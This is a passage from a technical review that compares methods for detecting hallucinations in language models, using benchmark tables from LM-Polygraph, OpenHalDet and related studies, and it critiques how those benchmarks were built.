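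| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.45 | −0.33 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Degree matrix | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| P(True) | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Sampling helps little on short answers. The degree matrix, which needs several extra answers to each question, beats sequence probability by 0.02 on CoQA and 0.04 on TriviaQA. On multiple-choice questions, sampling does worse than single-pass methods. With Stable LM on MMLU, sequence probability scored 0.52 and semantic entropy 0.22. OpenHalDet reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71 and lexical similarity had 0.52. A single pass gives the probability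 of each answer letter, which a handful of samples can only approximate.

SAR, which combines probability with agreement among samples, is the safest choice in LM-Polygraph for someone who needs one score for every task. It had the highest average over the translation and summarisation tests on Mistral, tied for the highest on Stable LM, and was among the best on question answering.

#### Summaries

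The scores based on agreement among samples clearly beat the others on XSum, but nearly all the summaries in that test were bad, as rated by AlignScore. On its scale of 0 to 1, Mistral's summaries averaged 0.07 and Stable LM's 0.03, while the same models' French–English translations averaged about 0.85. The reason may be that an untuned model given no examples often doesn't write a summary at all. A detector could therefore earn a good PRR just by finding the few outputs that resembled a summary, which is a different task from finding an invented year in an otherwise competent one.

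A different detector scores highest when outputs are graded with ROUGE-L. A version of pointwise mutual information that corrects only the tokens the model was unsure about had a PRR of 0.61 with Stable LM, far above every other score, but only 0.04 when outputs were graded with AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suspect a flaw in ROUGE-L. The high score also did not carry over to translation, where the detector did worse than chance, with a negative PRR for both models and both metrics.

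#### Translations

The best detector for translation depends on the quality metric. On Mistral's German–English translations, mean token entropy scores highest under COMET, at 0.51, while eccentricity scores highest under AlignScore, at 0.30. The degree matrix is second under AlignScore, at 0.29, but ranks below most of the other detectors under COMET.

A shared method may explain this. Eccentricity and the degree matrix use an entailment model to compare the samples, and AlignScore also estimates whether one text supports another. None of them is very sensitive to style, so they will tend to accept a clumsy translation that has the right meaning, whereas COMET scores it lower. AlignScore is then arguably the better quality measure for a study of hallucinations. But the detectors and AlignScore may also make the same mistakes, which would raise the PRR without any improvement in detection.

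Most of these translations were good, so both columns mainly measure how well a detector ranks ordinary translations by quality, not how well it finds hallucinations. In HalOmi, where translators marked the hallucinations, log-probability detected naturally occurring ones well across many languages.

### Does length decide which detector works?

Vashurin and colleagues also divided the outputs of both models by length into bands with about the same number of outputs. They then computed a PRR for each band, using AlignScore to grade the outputs.

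| Characters in the output | Sequence probability | SAR | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability falls from 0.71 to 0.26, while the degree matrix starts at 0.64, peaks at 0.78 and ends at 0.63. Probability appears to work for short outputs and sampling for long ones, and Vashurin and colleagues recommend choosing between them by output length.

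However, length and task change together here. Outputs of one or two characters are mostly MMLU answer letters, and the long ones are translations, summaries and maths solutions. GSM8K helps separate the two explanations because its reference solutions average 129 tokens, about four times the length of a translation or an XSum summary. If length were the cause, sampling should have its largest lead on GSM8K. Instead, sequence probability beat the degree matrix there with both models, by 0.47 to 0.34 with Mistral and 0.35 to 0.27 with Stable LM.

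The figures for long outputs also look too high. The degree matrix has a PRR of 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters, but when tasks were scored separately it reached at most 0.31 on XSum and the two translation sets, graded by AlignScore, and at most 0.34 on GSM8K, graded right or wrong. The researchers seem to have pooled the tasks within each length band. Summaries had AlignScores near 0 and translations had scores above 0.8, so a detector that only distinguished summaries from translations would get a high PRR on the pooled outputs. The degree matrix can probably do this, since several summaries of one article vary more than several translations of one sentence. The table is therefore useful for choosing one detector to run on a mix of tasks, but it is weak evidence that the degree matrix finds errors better in longer text.

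### OpenHalDet and the trained probes

Li and colleagues cover more tasks, including code and software tool use, but not translation. Their one multilingual dataset, Belebele, contains multiple-choice questions about short passages. Four instruction-tuned models answered all 17 datasets, and a fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, answered seven. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, and the researchers trained each probe separately for each dataset and model.

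The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each model, first among all detectors and then among those not trained on labelled answers. The question-answering figures are averages over eight datasets, and the summarisation figures come from XSum alone.

| Model | Questions, best | Questions, best without labels | Summaries, best | Summaries, best without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
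| Llama-3.2-3B | MIND, 0.78 | Perplexity, 0.71 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.70 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRISM, 0.82 | Perplexity, 0.76 | PRISM, 0.68 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | SAPLMA, 0.81 | Self-evaluation, 0.77 | MIND, 0.67 | Self-evaluation, 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | MIND, 0.78 | Self-evaluation, 0.74 | PRISM, 0.67 | Self-evaluation, 0.62 |

(SelfCheckGPT is the version with an entailment model. PRISM is a probe that adds a prompt before it reads the hidden states.)

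Hallucinations are harder to detect in summaries than in answers to questions for every model. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data. For Llama-3.2-3B, the test sets had 200 XSum summaries and 1,964 TriviaQA answers, which implies about 600 and 5,900 training examples. But the best detector that uses no labels also did worse on summaries with every model, though only slightly with Llama-3.2-3B, so training data can't explain the whole gap.

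The small XSum test also makes the ranking uncertain. SelfCheckGPT scores 0.70 with Llama-3.2-3B (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77) and PRISM scores 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70), so their intervals overlap.

#### What the family averages hide

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model doesn't guarantee better detection. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, their averages for black-box, grey-box and white-box detectors are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.70, so access appears to make almost no difference there.

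The white-box average combines two very different groups. The average is 0.80 for four probes (PRISM, SAPLMA, MIND and the semantic entropy probe) and 0.60 for the other four white-box detectors, which is less than perplexity alone. Training on labels explains some of this gap, but not all, because the ICR Probe also learns from labels and reads attention as well as hidden states, yet reached only 0.61.

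The best method also changes with the model. The semantic entropy probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.65 with Qwen3-8B, although the researchers retrained it for each model. MIND varied least of the four methods, with scores from 0.75 to 0.78.

#### Where the probes gain most

Probes have their largest advantage on questions where sampling-based detectors fail. The table compares the best of the four probes with the best detector that uses no labels.

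| Model | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: no labels | TruthfulQA: probe | TruthfulQA: no labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The lead is between zero and 0.06 on TriviaQA and between 0.06 and 0.19 on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The larger lead on TruthfulQA may mean that a probe can learn to detect errors that the model repeats in every sample. It could also mean that the probe has learned which subjects attract misconceptions, because questions from the same category appear in both the training and the test data. The TruthfulQA test had only about 154 answers, so the individual figures are rough.

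#### Why no score is below 0.50

The lowest AUROC in OpenHalDet's main table is 0.5006. None falls below 0.5 because Li and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether a high score meant an answer was right or wrong. They write in the appendix on confidence intervals that they "fix the score orientation on the full test set", using the same rule as in the main evaluation.

This rule matters mainly for the weak detectors, since a strong trained probe is very unlikely to be consistently backwards. On 200 summaries, half of them wrong, a useless detector would average about 0.53 under the rule. With Qwen3-14B, 11 of the 17 XSum scores are below 0.55, so most of those detectors may be no better than chance.

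#### A special case of semantic entropy

Semantic entropy does much worse in OpenHalDet than in other tests, with an average of 0.63 on questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.51 on maths. A likely cause is that the benchmark weights each sample by the probability the model gave to the whole text, without adjusting for length. Suppose two solutions disagree and their log-probabilities are −20 and −30. Their weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the entropy is about 0.0005, almost the same as if they had agreed. Long outputs routinely differ by this much in log-probability, so the score misses most of the disagreement it is supposed to measure.

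Lexical similarity used the same five samples and had an AUROC of 0.75 on maths with this model, so the samples did contain a signal. The result is little evidence of how semantic entropy would perform with weights adjusted for length, or with the simple counts used in the text-only version.

#### Can small models judge their own answers?

Results for P(True) also differ between the two benchmarks. It was no better than random in LM-Polygraph, and Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models they tested were too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. But in OpenHalDet, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA with a model of only 3 billion parameters. Ou and colleagues found that P(True) was the best of 16 methods on TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, at 0.86.

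Model size therefore cannot be the whole explanation. LM-Polygraph used models without instruction tuning, which may not have processed the request for a verdict as a question to answer. Size still has some effect, since P(True) fell to 0.65 with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Ou and colleagues found equally large changes elsewhere. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.85 and the degree matrix 0.76. With Llama-3.2-1B, sequence probability had 0.62 and the degree matrix 0.81. The degree matrix and the sum of eigenvalues have the best average rank in their study, but sequence probability, which needs no sampling, would have worked better for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA.

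### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so a detector has to work with a long text in which only the last few words matter to the user. Scoring the whole text and scoring only the answer both cause problems.

The sequence log-probability of a whole solution mostly reflects its length, and perplexity can hide one uncertain token in the answer. Scoring only the answer avoids both problems, but the last number often repeats the result of the final calculation, so the model gives it a high probability even if that calculation was wrong.

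Sampling avoids this if the detector compares only the final answers. Comparing complete solutions can be misleading, since two correct solutions may use different steps. On GSM8K in LM-Polygraph, lexical similarity had PRRs of 0.48 and 0.42 with the two models, while the degree matrix, which uses an entailment model, had 0.34 and 0.27. Entailment models are presumably poor at detecting whether one chain of arithmetic implies another.

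Ou and colleagues tested detectors on direct answers and on answers with reasoning, and concluded that the type of answer affects how well they work. Detection was especially difficult for direct answers to maths problems. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, all 16 methods had AUROCs between 0.35 and 0.55, but the model got so few of these problems right that the figures are imprecise.

In OpenHalDet, the models worked through maths problems step by step, and detectors did far better. MIND averaged 0.84 on the two maths datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. The step-by-step reasoning may not explain the improvement, because the models were also larger and made fewer mistakes. The highest AUROC in the benchmark was 0.9985, for self-evaluation with Qwen3-14B on the simpler maths set, SVAMP. That score may rest on very few mistakes, because nearly all the scores for that model and dataset are multiples of 1/675,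 which is what 5 wrong and 135 right answers would give.

LM-Polygraph's tests of stated confidence give a more direct comparison. In both versions the model answered and then gave its confidence in a second message, but in one it also reasoned before answering. The table gives the PRR without and then with reasoning.

| Model | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 → 0.28 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
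| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| Stable LM 2 12B Chat | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.22 |

Reasoning made stated confidence more informative on CoQA and less informative on TriviaQA for all three models, possibly because CoQA provides a passage to check answers against, whereas reasoning about a poorly remembered fact on TriviaQA may only produce arguments for a guess. Reasoning also changed some of the answers, so the two PRRs in each cell are based on partly different answers. These models were prompted to reason, and models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

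Reasoning can also help a model check text written by someone else. Qiu and colleagues found that reasoning and web search each helped language models spot planted errors, but neither solved the problem.

### Does a trained detector work on another task?

The OpenHalDet benchmark tested each probe only on held-out answers from the dataset it was trained on, so its results don't measure how well probes transfer to unfamiliar tasks. PRISM was designed to work better across subject areas, but the benchmark also retrained it for each dataset, so its scores don't show whether it does.

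On questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the SAPLMA probe scores 0.05 higher than perplexity, and on summaries it scores 0.02 higher. If SAPLMA loses more than that when it is moved to a new task, perplexity would be the better choice there, and it needs neither labels nor hidden states.

Losses in the transfer tests covered earlier were often larger. The simple probe of Farquhar and colleagues did worse on questions from another dataset, and in *PARALLAX* most probes fell to about chance on datasets they had not trained on, though the paper's figures conflict. Qiu and colleagues report the same difficulty for whole language models, where training on their planted errors helped a model recognise particular patterns of error but did not reliably improve detection on other data.

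Transfer between question answering and summarisation is likely to be especially difficult because "wrong" means different things in the two tasks. A probe trained on trivia learns signs that a statement is false or that the model hasn't learned the answer. When a model adds the year 2016 to a summary of an article that gives no date, it may have learned the correct year in training. Its hidden states may then look like those for a correct trivia answer, although a faithfulness test would label the year "unsupported". Even a probe that detected every false statement would miss this error. Transfer between trivia datasets should be easier, since the task and the meaning of the label stay the same.

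Differences in wording or length can also cause errors when a probe is transferred. If wrong answers in the trivia training set tended to be long, the probe may mark every summary as wrong because summaries are longer than trivia answers. If the summaries were equally long, this would not affect the AUROC on summarisation, but the threshold chosen on trivia would be useless.

A convincing transfer test would train a probe on one task, fix its layer, direction and threshold there, and then run it unchanged on another. It would compare the transferred probe with a probe trained on the new task, to measure how much performance drops, and with perplexity, to see whether the transferred probe is still worth using. All three should score the same outputs, and both probes should learn from the same number of labels, since a TriviaQA probe in OpenHalDet had about ten times as many as one for XSum.

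Detectors that need no training are less tied to a particular task, but the choice of detector and threshold may still not transfer. The best untrained detector in LM-Polygraph differs between MMLU and XSum, and a threshold tuned on one kind of question can miss its target on another.

### How far do results from small models apply to the strongest ones?

Most of the models in these comparisons have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models are much more capable. OpenHalDet includes three sizes of Llama, which allows a limited check of the effect of model size. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA.

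| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.720 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.825 | 0.759 | 0.743 |
| Perplexity | 0.831 | 0.910 | 0.788 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.762 | 0.878 | 0.858 |
| SAPLMA | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.871 |
| MIND | 0.860 | 0.869 | 0.865 |

All seven sampling-based detectors did worse with the 70-billion-parameter model than with the smallest one, and the same was true on SQuAD. The probes did about as well or better. The sampling-based detectors may do worse because a better model's remaining errors are more often consistent across samples. Ou and colleagues also found that larger models generally had lower uncertainty scores, which leaves less variation for a detector to use.

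The pattern isn't universal, since six of the seven sampling scores on TruthfulQA were higher with the largest Llama than with the smallest. The three models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. Among the smaller models that Ou and colleagues studied, many detectors improved as model size increased. For example, the score for sequence probability on TriviaQA rose from 0.68 with Qwen3-1.7B to 0.85 with Qwen3-4B. A trend among small models may therefore stop or reverse among larger ones.

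Some tests used commercial or very large models. In LM-Polygraph's tests of GPT-4o mini, methods based on sampled answers reached PRRs of up to 0.60 on TriviaQA, against 0.55 for the best version of stated confidence. On MMLU, stated confidence did better, with 0.44 against 0.32. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral showed the same reversal, which is some evidence that the small model was a fair guide to the commercial one in this case. Ou and colleagues included DeepSeek-V3 and found that, on average, detectors did better with it than with the small Qwen and Llama models on TriviaQA and GSM8K, but worse on the programming set HumanEval.

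Companies that sell access to a model through a website normally don't share its hidden states, so only they can use the probes that did best on OpenHalDet. Everyone else can choose among stated confidence, sampling, token probabilities where the company provides them, and a separate checker.

Qiu and colleagues tested more recent commercial models as checkers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models read encyclopaedia-style passages, half of which contained planted errors. They could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a model that always did so would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84%, while most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%. On records of AI agents at work, where the checker had to notice an invented plan or a misread result, the best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

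Those figures measure how well a model finds errors that someone else put into a text, not whether its own probabilities, samples or stated confidence would reveal its own errors. The passages about invented people and things come closer to testing this. Stronger models were generally more likely to express uncertainty about them, while some smaller ones gave a definite verdict and so caught more of the inventions. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects overconfidence.
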